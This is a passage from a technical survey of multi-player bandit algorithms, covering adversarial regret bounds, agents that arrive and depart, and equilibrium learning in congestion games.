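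Everything depends on the adversary being oblivious. An adaptive adversary, who sees the agents' past choices before setting the next rewards, can force linear regret, as Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* for two agents and three resources. From the past, the adversary works out how likely each agent is to pick each resource next:

- If an agent will pick some resource with probability at least 3/4, the adversary makes that resource worth 0 and the others worth 1. The agents lose at least 3/4 in such a round, while the best fixed pair loses at most 2/3 on average.
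- Otherwise, the agents will collide with probability at least 1/64, and the adversary makes every resource worth 1. The two agents together then lose at least 1/32 on average.

Regret is therefore at least T/32, even with collision information, unless the agents share a source of randomness. This result contradicts a remark by Alatur and colleagues that a standard technique extends their algorithm to adaptive adversaries.

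### One agent chooses for everybody

A single agent can achieve a regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ with Exp3, the randomised rule that Tekin and Liu's agents used. To estimate a resource's total reward, the agent divides each reward it receives there by its probability of choosing that resource. If it chooses a resource a tenth of the time, a reward of 0.6 counts as 6, to make up for the nine rounds in ten when it doesn't observe that resource's reward.

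Alatur and colleagues have one agent, the coordinator, run Exp3 over whole sets of N resources, because the random choices of several agents running it separately would often collide. The coordinator takes a random resource from the chosen set and assigns the others to its followers. It learns only from its own rewards, so the followers never have to report theirs.

The agents have collision information, which they use to pass on the assignments. The coordinator waits on the resource meant for a follower, and the follower tries all K resources in turn until the two collide. With N − 1 followers, this takes (N − 1)K rounds, so the agents keep each assignment for a block of τ rounds. Longer blocks mean fewer announcements but also fewer chances to learn. Ignoring N and K, announcements add regret of order T/τ and slower learning adds $\sqrt{T\tau}$. The two are equal at $\tau=T^{1/3}$, which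 gives $T^{2/3}$. The full bound is

$$4N^{4/3}K^{2/3}(\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+O(N^2\log T).$$

### A slow agent and a fast one

Bubeck and colleagues proved a regret bound of $O(K^2\sqrt{T\log K\log T})$ for two agents with collision information. In their algorithm, one agent, Alice, changes resource only about √T times. The other, Bob, knows which resource she is using and runs a version of Exp3 on the rest. They share their observations by colliding whenever Alice moves and at fixed intervals.

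Alice can move this rarely and still choose with the right probabilities. Suppose she should use each of two resources with probability 0.5, and new information changes the target to 0.52 for the first and 0.48 for the second. She stays where she is with probability 0.96 and otherwise goes to the first resource, so she is on the first with probability 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. If she had instead chosen again at random using the new probabilities, she would have moved about half the time.

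This works only if the new target does not depend on which resource Alice is using. Normally it does, because an agent observes only the resource it uses. This is why a single agent that rarely switches cannot achieve regret below about $T^{2/3}$. Bubeck and colleagues solve the problem by choosing at random whether Alice's or Bob's observation counts, with probabilities set so that the recorded reward does not reveal which resource Alice was using.

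Without collision information, the agents can no longer exchange observations this way. Bubeck and colleagues instead reserve resource 1 for Bob. Alice keeps each of her choices for a block of about √T rounds. Bob starts each block knowing only that resource 1 is safe, and occasionally tries others. If one gives him a positive reward, Alice is not using it, so he can use it without colliding for the rest of the block. Regret is about $KT^{3/4}$.

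For this to work, low external regret is not enough for Alice. Bubeck and colleagues give an example with three resources:

| Part of the game | Resource 1 pays | Resource 2 pays | Resource 3 pays | Alice uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 0 | 0 | resource 1 |
| Middle third | 0 | 1 | 0 | resource 2 |
| Last third | 1 | 1 | 0 | resource 3 |

Alice earns 2T/3, the same as she would have earned by staying on resource 1 or 2, so her external regret is zero. But Bob can earn at most T/3, because Alice occupies the only good resource until the last third of the rounds. Together they earn at most T, while they could have earned 4T/3 by staying on resources 1 and 2, one on each. Alice therefore uses an algorithm with low swap regret, which means she could not have gained much by replacing every use of one resource with another. In the example, she would have gained T/3 by using resource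 1 whenever she used resource 3.

With more agents, each has its own block length, and regret rises to about

$$NK^{3/2}\,T^{1-1/(2N)}.$$

For five agents, the bound grows as $T^{0.9}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound with ten resources falls below $NT$, the most the agents could lose, only after $10^{15}$ rounds.

Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that two agents with neither collision information nor shared randomness cannot achieve regret better than $T^{2/3}$, and that the exponent might get worse with more agents.

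### When the adversary can use only so many zeros

Shi and Shen (2020), in *On No-Sensing Adversarial Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision Communications*, made signalling usable again by measuring how much an adversary can disrupt it. Under reward-only feedback, a receiver interprets a long run of zero rewards as a collision, so an adversary can corrupt a message by setting rewards to zero. If no resource pays zero for more than about $T^\alpha$ rounds in a row, agents who know α can repeat each bit for slightly longer than that, and receivers then decode every message correctly.

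Their algorithm otherwise resembles that of Alatur and colleagues, and its regret is about $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$. For five agents, this grows more slowly than $T^{0.9}$ if α is below 0.7. If the agents don't know α, they start with an estimate of zero and raise it whenever they detect a failed message, and regret is then about $T^{(5+\alpha)/6}$. Neither exponent depends on N, but both approach 1 as the runs of zeros get longer.

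### Gan's theorem

Gan's *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* refutes the conjecture. For any N from 2 to K − 1, the agents have a strategy whose regret against every oblivious adversary is

$$O\big(N^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}\,\log^2(KNT)\big).$$

The bound is N times a central planner's, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also applies when agents have collision information, and for more than two agents it is the first bound of this kind that grows only polynomially with N. A Lean formalisation covers the whole proof except the claims about computing time.

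**Zero rewards that block a message also limit regret.** If every resource gives zero reward, no message gets through, but the agents also miss out on no reward. Gan therefore measures a delay by how many resources gave a positive reward while the agents were waiting, rather than by the number of rounds.

A message is a string of bits. In each message round, a schedule known to all agents picks some of the bits at random, as well as a parity, odd or even. If the sum of those bits has that parity, the sender stays away from the receiver's resource. Otherwise it collides with the receiver. The receiver therefore learns the parity of those bits if it gets a positive reward, and learns nothing if it gets a zero. For example, if it learns that bits 1 and 2 have an odd sum, bits 1 and 3 have an even sum, and bit 3 is odd, the message must be 101. The receiver can recover the message from any set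 of positive rewards that is varied enough, so the adversary cannot stop the message by blocking one bit.

If g resources yield a positive reward in some round, the receiver learns a parity with probability at least g/(8NK). The agents lose at most g in that round, since the best N resources cannot yield more in total. Learning each parity therefore adds at most about 8NK to the expected regret, or 400 with five agents and ten resources, regardless of when the adversary sets rewards to zero.

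**One agent explores while the others rarely move.** The conjecture was plausible because learning seems to require frequent switches, and the agents would have to communicate every switch. Gan's coordinator redraws its own resource every round without telling anyone, and it avoids the followers because it assigned their resources. The followers keep the same resources for long periods and switch according to the same kind of rule as Alice.

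To keep this rule valid, the agents record at most one reward per round, and they record each resource with a preset probability regardless of who is using it. The followers report their records when an assignment ends. The coordinator then reconstructs what it would have known in each round if the reports had been immediate.

The expected number of reassignments is of order $\sqrt{NT/K}$, and each adds regret of order NK log(KNT). Multiplying the two gives

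$$NK\cdot\sqrt{\frac{NT}{K}}=N^{3/2}\sqrt{KT},$$

with one logarithm. In a million rounds, five agents on ten resources would be reassigned about 700 times, ignoring constants.

**A public table replaces shared randomness.** The schedule must be random, and the adversary must not know it when choosing the rewards. In Gan's scheme, the agents agree in advance on a table of a huge number of complete schedules, one per row, which the adversary may read. Once the rewards are fixed, the coordinator secretly picks a row at random. The schedules perform well on average for any sequence of rewards, so knowing the whole table does not help the adversary.

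The coordinator still has to tell the followers which row it picked. Bubeck and colleagues had used the same method with collision information, which makes it easy to send the row number. Without collision information, the agents have to communicate before they share a schedule. In Gan's solution, a follower first stays on a resource, leaving it at times set by a public pattern. The coordinator recognises this pattern from its own positive rewards. It then comes and goes in a pattern determined by its row, and the follower rules out rows that don't match that pattern.

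The coordinator cannot tell when every follower has the right row, so it counts its own positive rewards and starts the main phase once the count is high enough that every follower almost certainly has it. This opening stage adds the second logarithm to the bound.

### What the bound means for five agents

With five agents, ten resources, a million rounds and a constant of 1, Gan's bound is about 11 million. The agents could lose at most NT = 5 million, so the bound is not useful for this game. The theorem matters because it shows how regret grows. The table gives each bound as a percentage of NT. It uses Alatur and colleagues' own constants for their bound and sets the constants in the others to 1. For Bubeck and colleagues' bound, it also leaves out logarithms.

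| | Agents observe | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | all agents' rewards | 0.14% | 0.00014% |
| Alatur and colleagues | own reward and collisions | 42% | 0.42% |
| Bubeck and colleagues | own reward | 794% | 200% |
| Gan | own reward | 222% | 0.70% |

With these constants, Gan's bound falls below $NT$ at about 7.6 million rounds, but below Alatur and colleagues' bound only at about $10^{14}$ rounds. The strategy is also far from practical, because the number of entries in the table grows as $T^{9/2}$, ignoring logarithms, and is on the order of $10^{27}$ for a million rounds.

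### Can N be unknown?

All the algorithms above take N as an input. Gan's and the others for reward-only feedback also assume labels. With collision information, the agents can work out both N and their labels. The seating and hopping routine of SIC-MMAB uses only collisions, so the adversary cannot interfere with it. The agents could then run Gan's strategy if they had already agreed on a table for each possible N.

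Gan does not state this result, but it follows from combining the two guarantees. The extra regret is at most about NK(log T + 2) + N², or roughly 800 in the example. Agents that know T, share a clock and observe collisions can therefore achieve √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing N. The same routine would also let the algorithm of Alatur and colleagues run without knowing N. Boursier and Perchet list T as the only thing that algorithm needs, although its 2019 version assumes that N is known.

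*Multi-user Multi-armed Bandits for Uncoordinated Spectrum Access* (Bande and Veeravalli, 2018) had already proposed an algorithm that needs to know neither N nor T. Each agent runs its own version of Exp3 and keeps a resource for a block of about √T rounds. If it collides at the start of a block, it draws again until it is alone. The stated regret is $O(T^{3/4})$, with a constant that contains $K^N$. For five agents and ten resources, this bound exceeds NT until about $10^{20}$ rounds.

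The proof also has a gap, because it applies a single-agent guarantee to each agent separately, as if the other agents did not restrict its choices. If one resource always gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, the guarantee would imply that two agents can each earn a total reward of nearly $T$, although only one can use the rewarding resource at a time. The $T^{3/4}$ bound may still be true, but proving it would require a different argument.

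Under reward-only feedback, Bubeck and colleagues, Gan, and Shi and Shen all assume that N is known, and Gan lists agents without labels as an open problem. The counting method of Huang and colleagues does not extend to this setting, because it needs a resource that reliably gives rewards while the agents count, and an adversary need not provide one.

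## What happens when agents arrive and leave?

In the collision model, regret can stay logarithmic if agents join at different times and never leave. If agents can leave without warning, worst-case regret is at least of order √T, even when only one leaves. The ACE algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate for agents that share no clock.

In this section, N counts all the agents that ever take part, $n_t$ counts those active in round t, and m is an upper limit on $n_t$. Values are homogeneous and the resources are numbered from best to worst, so regret is

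$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k\le n_t}\mu_k-\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward of the agents}].$$

Arrivals and departures must be few compared with T. Rosenski and colleagues point out that if agents can come and go in every round, they may not stay long enough to learn anything, in which case every algorithm has linear regret.

### Why departures are harder than arrivals

Agents that signal by colliding need a common clock, which a newcomer may lack. Every arrival or departure also makes an earlier count of the agents out of date.

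Even agents that never signal or count have trouble with departures. Suppose four agents hold resources worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If a fifth agent arrives, it should take the next-best resource, and nobody else has to move. But if the agent on the 0.9 resource leaves, the agent on the 0.6 resource should replace it. Until then, the three remaining agents earn 2.1 per round when they could earn 2.4. The agent that should move has no reason to, because its own rewards have not changed.

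*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, which introduces ACE, shows how a UCB learner can miss such an opening for a time proportional to T. Agent 1 has settled on the better of two resources by round 0.1T, when agent 2 arrives. Agent 2 always collides on the better resource and gets nothing from it, so it settles for the other one and tries the better one less and less often. Agent 1 leaves at round 0.6T, but agent 2 may not try the better resource again for a long time.

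In a million-round game with UCB1 and resources worth 0.9 and 0.8, agent 2 tries the better resource again when its bonus there reaches about 0.8. After s failures the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log t/s}$, so log t has to rise by 0.32, and t by 38%, for each further try. Agent 2 has played 500,000 rounds when agent 1 leaves, so it may need up to 190,000 more before it detects the departure. This wait can be ten times as long in a game with ten times as many rounds.

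MEGA, whose exploration probability falls as 1/t, has a similar weakness. Rosenski and colleagues prove that its regret can be linear with just two agents and two resources. In their example, one agent arrives halfway through the game and the other leaves some time later. Boursier and Perchet's survey gives MEGA regret of order $xT^{2/3}$ for x arrivals and departures, but this example shows that the rate cannot hold in general.

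### Restarting on a shared clock

Rosenski and colleagues' own solution, dynamic musical chairs, restarts the musical chairs algorithm every $T_1$ rounds. A vacant resource or a wrong count of agents then lasts only until the next restart. The agents need a shared clock so that they restart together, an upper bound x on the total number of arrivals and departures, and a lower bound ε on the gaps between neighbouring resources among the best m + 1. The proof also assumes that no agent arrives or leaves while the others are learning.

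If the learning phase takes $T_0$ rounds, each restart adds about $mT_0$ to the regret bound, and each arrival or departure adds at most $2T_1$. The total is of order

$$\frac{T}{T_1}\,mT_0+xT_1.$$

Rosenski and colleagues set $T_1$ to about $\sqrt{T\,T_0/x}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{xT}$, ignoring logarithms and factors in $K$, $m$ and the gap. This bound holds with high probability, as does the one for the original algorithm.

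Learning again in every epoch takes a long time. With ten resources, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, $T_0$ is about 400,000 rounds in a million-round game. With ten arrivals and departures, the formula for $T_1$ gives too few rounds for the learning phase unless T exceeds about four million. In their simulations, Rosenski and colleagues used 3,000 learning rounds instead. They started with five agents on ten resources and let agents leave and arrive in turn. Dynamic musical chairs did worse than MEGA over 500,000 rounds and better over six million. Rosenski and colleagues attribute its worse result in the shorter game to the restarts.

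Hanawal and Darak adapted trekking to this setting. One version needs no epochs and incurs regret only when an agent arrives or leaves. In their simulations, its advantage over dynamic musical chairs grew with the number of agents and the rate of turnover. But Boursier and Perchet note in their survey that a later algorithm by Hanawal and Darak has no guarantee if several changes happen in quick succession.

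### Agents that join but never leave

In the paper that introduced SIC-MMAB, Boursier and Perchet also present DYN-MMAB, for agents that arrive at any time and stay until the end. The agents see only their own rewards, and they know how many rounds remain but not what round it is.

A new agent chooses uniformly at random among all K resources. As in Lugosi and Mehrabian's first algorithm, collisions during random play don't distort its ranking of the free resources. A resource where another agent has settled always gives the new agent zero reward. On a free resource worth μ, each try yields a positive reward with probability at least μ/e, so the agent can safely conclude that a resource is taken after about $2e\log T/\mu$ zeros in a row. For μ = 0.5 and a million rounds, that is about 150 zeros. Once the agent has identified the best free resource, it tries to claim it and settles there permanently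 after its first positive reward.

The regret is

$$O\left(\frac{NK\log T}{\bar\Delta^2}+\frac{N^2K\log T}{\mu_N}\right),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest gap between neighbouring resources among the best N + 1. All these gaps matter because agents claim the resources in order, so each agent has to find the single best one that is left.

DYN-MMAB doesn't need to know a lower bound on the gap or the number of agents. But an agent never removes a resource from its list of taken ones, so the algorithm doesn't work if agents leave. Boursier and Perchet suggest restarting it at regular intervals in that case, which again requires a shared clock.

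### Agents that are active at random

Many small radio devices stay in the network but transmit only occasionally. Richard, Boursier and Perchet (2023), in *Constant or logarithmic regret in asynchronous multiplayer bandits*, model this by making each agent active with probability p in each round, independently of the others. A central planner, who knows N, K and p, assigns the agents to resources before learning which of them will be active. If ℓ agents share resource k, its expected reward is

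$$\mu_k\,\ell p(1-p)^{\ell-1},$$

since it pays only when exactly one of them is active.

Agents now outnumber resources, and the best allocation may put some of them on a poor resource to avoid crowding. With 30 agents, p = 0.01 and resources worth 0.8 and 0.5, the best allocation puts 26 agents on the better resource and four on the other. This earns 0.1812 per round, compared with 0.1793 if all 30 use the better one. The four agents also keep providing information about the worse resource, so the planner never has to give up reward to explore it. Richard and colleagues prove that regret then stays below a constant, however long the game lasts.

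If the best allocation leaves some resources empty, the planner has to sacrifice reward to test them. This happens, for example, with three agents, p = 0.1 and resources worth 0.99 and 0.01. Regret is then logarithmic, with a term of $\log T/\Delta_k$ for each empty resource k, where the gap $\Delta_k$ is the difference between its value and that of the worst resource in use. Since the planner doesn't know which case applies, the algorithm, Cautious Greedy, keeps at least one agent on every resource until it has enough evidence that leaving some empty would be better. Richard and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match how its regret depends on T and the gaps.

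The 2023 version has the agents report to the planner in every round. The published version, *Constant or Logarithmic Regret in Asynchronous Multiplayer Bandits with Limited Communication* (2024), needs only O(log T) communications. The decentralised problem remains open. Two agents could signal by colliding, but only when both are active. If each is active with probability p, one bit takes about $(\log T)/p^2$ rounds, which is about 138,000 when p = 0.01 and T is one million.

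In this model nobody leaves for good, so the best allocation never changes and the agents don't have to look for vacancies.

### How ACE keeps track of occupied resources

ACE stands for "adaptive change between exploration and exploitation". Fan and colleagues allow agents to arrive and leave at any time, without a shared clock. An agent observes its collisions and knows K and T, but not the current round or when it will leave. It also knows an upper limit m on the number of agents active at once, which must be at most K/2.

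Each agent keeps a list of resources that it believes others have occupied, and plays in pairs of rounds. While exploring, it picks a random resource that isn't on its list and normally uses it in both rounds. With a small probability ε, it spends the second round checking a random resource from the list instead. An agent that has settled on a resource follows the same pattern, but uses its own resource instead of picking a random one.

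An agent that has settled therefore uses its resource at least once in any two consecutive rounds, even if its pairs don't line up with those of other agents. If an exploring agent uses a resource twice in a row without a collision, it can be sure that no agent has settled there.

The agent keeps a queue of recent observations for each resource and uses these queues to update its list. The table shows what the agent records and how it decides.

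| | Agent records whether | Share if occupied | Share if free | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource not on the list | both rounds of a pair had collisions | at least 90% | at most 82% | add at 85% |
| Resource on the list | a check had no collision | at most 10% | at least 18% | remove at 14.2% |

The queues hold 866 log T and 570 log T observations respectively, enough to make an error very unlikely. The figures for free resources rely on the limit of K/2, which ensures that an exploring agent picks any given resource with probability at most 1/m. This keeps a free resource uncrowded enough to look free. If the list has m or more entries, at least one must be wrong, because there are at most m − 1 other agents. The agent then checks only listed resources until it has removed enough of them.

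An exploring agent settles on a resource when its confidence interval for that resource lies above those for all other unlisted resources and the agent has just used the resource twice without a collision. If the agent later finds that a listed resource has become free and might be better than its own, it starts exploring again.

### Why checking costs √(T log T)

When an agent leaves, another agent must check the vacant resource about 570 log T times to notice. It checks a resource in a fraction ε of its pairs of rounds, and each check falls on the vacant one with probability at least 1/m. Noticing the departure therefore takes up to about 1,141m log T/ε rounds.

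One departure can also lead to several moves. If the agent on the best resource leaves, the agent on the second-best may move up, which creates another vacancy, and so on. Each departure can free up to m resources in this way, and up to m agents have to notice each of them. With N agents, that makes at most $m^2N$ discoveries. The checks themselves also lose reward, because the agent leaves its own resource and may collide with another agent. Together, the regret is at most

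$$\frac{1141\,m^3N\log T}{\varepsilon}+2\varepsilon NT.$$

More frequent checks reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1141\,m^3\log T}{2T}},$$

and is then about $96\,m^{3/2}N\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### Why exploration costs log T/Δ²

Let Δ be the smallest gap between neighbouring resources among the best m + 1. To tell two neighbours apart, an agent has to try each on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ times. A single agent running UCB1 would lose only about Δ each time it tried the slightly worse one, for a total of order log T/Δ. Under ACE, however, an agent keeps choosing uniformly among all unlisted resources until it can identify the best. Many of its tries go to much worse resources or end in collisions, so its average loss per round doesn't shrink with Δ.

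An agent may also have to explore again after each vacancy, up to m times. With N agents and K resources, exploration adds $576e\,mKN\log T/\Delta^2$ to the bound. The full theorem is

$$R(T)\le\frac{576e\,mKN\log T}{\Delta^2}+96\,m^{3/2}N\sqrt{T\log T}+7704\,m^2KN\log T+(4e\,mKN)^2.$$

If the agents know only that at most K/2 of them are active at once, they can use K/2 in place of m. The bound has no separate term for the number of arrivals and departures, but N reflects it because each agent arrives and leaves once. The bound grows in proportion to N, whereas the bound for dynamic musical chairs grows only as √x. But ACE doesn't need a clock, a bound on the gap or a limit on the number of changes.

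### The theorem and the simulations

Fan and colleagues simulated ten agents on 20, 50 and 100 resources, with 50 runs each. The worst resource was worth 0.1 and each of the others 0.05 more than the one below it. The schedules of arrivals and departures imply that T was two million.

With 20 resources and m = 10, the theorem gives a bound of about 21 billion. Ten agents on resources worth at most 1 can lose no more than 20 million in two million rounds, so the bound is about a thousand times the largest possible loss. With 100 resources, the bound is 114 billion. Even with 20, it falls below the trivial bound NT only after about four billion rounds. The formula for ε gives about 2 with 20 resources, which isn't a probability, so the theorem caps ε at 1/K, or 0.05.

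The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these games, since it assumes values between 0 and 1 and the best resource was worth 1.05, 2.55 or 5.05. The simulated agents also can't have used the paper's confidence intervals. With those intervals, an agent needs about 139,000 collision-free tries of each of the two best resources to tell them apart. An agent choosing at random among 20 resources tries each about 100,000 times in two million rounds, so no agent would settle. Regret would then reach several million, but the plot in the version published at AAMAS 2026 ends at 300,000. The simulations probably used smaller constants, which the paper doesn't report.

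Agents arrived and left on two kinds of schedule. In the random one, each agent arrived in the first half of the game and left in the second, and ACE and selfish UCB had the lowest regret. The other was designed so that agents on good resources left early. In one version, three agents arrived at round 80,000, three others left at round 100,000, and four stayed throughout. Regret then grew linearly for DYN-MMAB, MCTopM, Game of Thrones and Xu and colleagues' algorithm for selfish agents. Selfish UCB did well at first, but its regret later grew linearly too, while ACE's levelled off.

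Most of these algorithms were not designed to handle departures. Dynamic musical chairs was, and its regret also levelled off, but at a much higher level. However, Fan and colleagues ran it without the shared clock it requires. Each agent instead restarted every T/5 rounds after its own arrival and spent half of each period exploring. The result shows that the algorithm depends on a shared clock, but it does not show how the algorithm compares with ACE when agents have one.

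Adding random noise to the UCB scores didn't prevent the late rise in regret either. This variant had looked better in the simulations in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits Without Collision Sensing Information* (Trinh and Combes, 2021). There, a new agent arrived every 1,000 rounds on average and stayed for about 10,000, with about eight agents present at a time. The agents earned 95% of what an all-knowing planner would have earned. Their stays were too short for any agent to build up a record that would keep it away from a vacant resource for hundreds of thousands of rounds. A steady loss of 5% is still linear regret, but this is expected when new agents keep arriving and have to learn from scratch.

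### Can regret be logarithmic when agents leave?

Neither Rosenski and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound for games with departures. A short argument gives a lower bound for two agents, which holds even if they know every resource's value, share a clock and observe their collisions.

Suppose both agents stay for the whole game. As long as they use different resources, neither can tell whether the other is still there, because its own rewards would be the same either way. Only a collision shows that the other agent is present, and each collision reduces their combined reward by $\mu_1+\mu_2$. Let C be the expected number of collisions. If we divide the game into about 2C + 1 equal blocks, then in at least one block the chance of any collision is at most one half.

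Now suppose one of the agents leaves at the start of that block. With probability at least one half, the other behaves throughout the block as if nothing had happened. When two agents don't collide, at most one of them is on the best resource in any round, so at least one of the two spends half of the block or more elsewhere, on average. If that agent is the one that remains, it loses at least $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_2$ in each of those rounds. Its expected loss is therefore at least

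$$\frac{\Delta T}{4(2C+1)}.$$

If the agents collide rarely, this loss is large, and if they collide often, the collisions themselves are expensive. Whatever the agents do, there is a departure time for which regret is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta(\mu_1+\mu_2)\,T}{8}}.$$

For resources worth 0.9 and 0.8, this is about 145 over a million rounds, and ten times that over a hundred million. For a fixed number of agents and fixed resource values, the regret of ACE and dynamic musical chairs therefore grows as slowly with T as possible, up to logarithmic factors.

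The argument requires that agents can leave at any point in the game without warning. It doesn't rule out logarithmic regret if all departures happen before some fixed round that doesn't depend on the game's length. The agents could then check at a rate of about 1/t, which adds up to only about log T checks.

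## What is guaranteed when each agent learns for itself?

An agent can keep its external regret at order √T without knowing the number of players, N, because the guarantee holds whatever the other agents do. But even if every agent does so, their total payoff may be poor and they may never settle into a Nash equilibrium. Algorithms that do approach an equilibrium have slower rates, and their parameter settings or bounds depend on N.

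In round t, agent j would receive $r_k(\ell_k^{-j}(t)+1)$ on average from resource k. The agent can treat these values as arbitrarily changing rewards, since it neither controls them nor needs to know how they arise. If it runs Exp3, its external regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, however many other agents there are and whenever they arrive or leave. The linear regret that an adaptive adversary forces in the collision model does not contradict this bound, because that result concerns the agents' combined reward.

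The √T rate is harder to achieve when each agent picks a set of d out of K resources, because there may be a huge number of sets. CongestEXP, the algorithm in *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), keeps one weight per resource instead of one per set, and picks a set with probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. Each agent's external regret is $O(dK\sqrt T)$ with a step size of $1/\sqrt T$, which requires knowing T but not the number of agents, N. Exp3 run over whole sets has regret of about √T times the square root of the number of sets. CongestEXP has the worse bound when agents pick five out of ten resources, where dK is 50 and the square root is about 16, but the better bound for ten out of twenty, where they are 200 and about 430.

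### What low external regret is worth

In the sharing model with homogeneous values, low external regret guarantees about half of the best welfare. Let a* be the best allocation, and suppose agent j had always used the resource that a* assigns to it. Whenever that resource was empty, the agent would have received its full value. In round t, the agents' payoffs from switching one at a time would therefore add up to at least $W^*-W(a(t))$. Summing over all rounds gives

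$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(a(t))\;\ge\;\frac{W^*}{2}-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j^{\text{ext}}(T).$$

Dong and colleagues derive a more general bound of this kind. Their algorithm doesn't use N, but N appears in the bound because the regrets of all N agents add up.

The collision model has no such lower bound. Suppose two agents share resources worth 1 and 0.1, and each picks the better one with probability 10/11. An agent then earns 1/11 on average from either resource, so neither can gain by changing its strategy, and external regret and Nash regret are both zero. Yet together they earn an average of 0.18 per round, when they could earn 1.1.

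Low external regret doesn't ensure a Nash equilibrium either. If every agent's external regret grows more slowly than T, the record of their joint choices approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over allocations from which no agent would gain by committing to one resource in advance. Every Nash equilibrium is in this set, but so is the cycle in which two agents move through all four combinations of servers and Nash regret grows linearly. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that some coarse correlated equilibria even include choices that are worse than an alternative whatever the other agents do. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (Chen and Lu, 2016) notes that convergence results for generic algorithms usually concern the average of the agents' past play, not their current play.

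### Why congestion games have a potential function

Congestion games are more promising than games in general because they have the potential function Φ introduced earlier. When one agent switches resources, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. To see why, suppose agents join a resource one at a time and each adds to Φ the payoff it receives on arrival. The last one adds $r_k(\ell_k)$, which is also its payoff in the final allocation. All users of a resource have the same average payoff, so any of them can count as the last. If that agent moves to resource k′, Φ loses the agent's old payoff, $r_k(\ell_k)$, and gains its new one, $r_{k'}(\ell_{k'}+1)$.

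Every improving move raises Φ and there are finitely many allocations, so agents that take turns making such moves must eventually stop. They stop at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

This argument fails when a resource is worth different amounts to different agents, because the last arrival's payoff then depends on who it is. With equal splitting and positive values, however, it still works for logarithms. If $\mu_{jk}$ is what resource k is worth to agent j, the quantity

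$$\sum_j\log\mu_{j,a_j}-\sum_k\sum_{i=1}^{\ell_k}\log i$$

changes by the logarithm of the moving agent's new payoff divided by its old one. Improving moves therefore still end in an equilibrium, although the theorems below assume the first kind of potential.

Taking turns requires coordination. If two agents on one of two equal servers both move to the other, they can go back and forth forever. Learning algorithms avoid such jumps by changing probabilities gradually. Let $x_{jk}$ be the probability that agent j picks resource k. The expected potential then has the slope

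$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi]}{\partial x_{jk}}=\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(\ell_k^{-j}+1)\big],$$

which is agent j's own expected payoff on resource k. If each agent shifts probability towards whatever pays it more, the group climbs the potential together, though no agent can compute it.

Multiplicative weights, a learning rule each agent can run on its own, is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if its steps are small enough. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, showed that in continuous time the rule leads to equilibria without randomisation in almost all congestion games. According to Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, a version with discrete steps can cycle or become chaotic with only two agents.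 Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that equilibria of the same game often differ vastly in total cost, so reaching one may not be enough.

### Finite-time bounds on Nash regret

Cui and colleagues proved the first bounds on Nash regret that don't grow with the number of sets an agent can choose from. When agents see the reward of each resource they use, the decentralised algorithm has Nash regret of order

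$$N^2K^{3/2}\,T^{5/6}.$$

With a central coordinator, the regret is of order $K\sqrt{NT}$. The decentralised algorithm has no guarantee for an agent whose opponents don't also run it. Cui and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could give guarantees both when every agent runs it and when an agent's opponents don't.

Panageas and colleagues found a method that is simple when each agent picks a single resource per round. The agent estimates costs the way Exp3 estimates rewards, and moves probability away from resources with high estimated costs. The step size in round t is $t^{-3/5}$, and the agent keeps every probability at or above $t^{-1/5}$, or 1/K in early rounds. When agents choose sets of several resources, each agent tracks the probability of using each resource, then finds a mix of at most K + 1 sets that produces those probabilities.

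Ignoring logarithms, each agent's external regret is of order $K^2T^{4/5}$ against any opponents. If all $N$ agents use the algorithm, Nash regret is of order $N^{3/2}K^{5/2}T^{4/5}$. The default settings don't depend on $N$, so agents can run the algorithm without knowing it. If they know $N$ and $K$, they can choose better settings and reduce the factor $N^{3/2}K^{5/2}$ to $N^{1.3}K^{1.4}$. The Nash regret bound depends on $N$ because the slope of the potential can change faster when there are more agents, at a rate of up to order $N^2\sqrt K$.

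Parameter choices that improve one guarantee can weaken the other. With a step size of order $t^{-3/4}$ and a minimum probability of order $t^{-1/4}$, external regret improves to $T^{3/4}$ because the agent spends fewer rounds on resources it estimates to be poor. But its cost estimates become noisier, so the average gain from deviating falls more slowly, as $T^{-1/8}$ instead of $T^{-1/5}$.

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to agents that see only the total cost of their set. External regret is again of order $T^{4/5}$, but both the step size and the amount of exploration now depend on N. The exponent of K in the regret bound is 2.8 in the paper's summary but 5.5 in its theorems. When each agent picks one resource, the total is the cost of that resource, so the earlier algorithm already covers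 that case.

The table shows how long four agents with two resources need before the average gain from deviating is at most 0.1. All constants are 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

| | Nash regret | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, central coordinator | $K\sqrt{NT}$ | 1,600 |
| Cui and colleagues, decentralised | $N^2K^{3/2}T^{5/6}$ | $9\times10^{15}$ |
| Panageas and colleagues, N unknown | $N^{3/2}K^{5/2}T^{4/5}$ | $2\times10^{13}$ |
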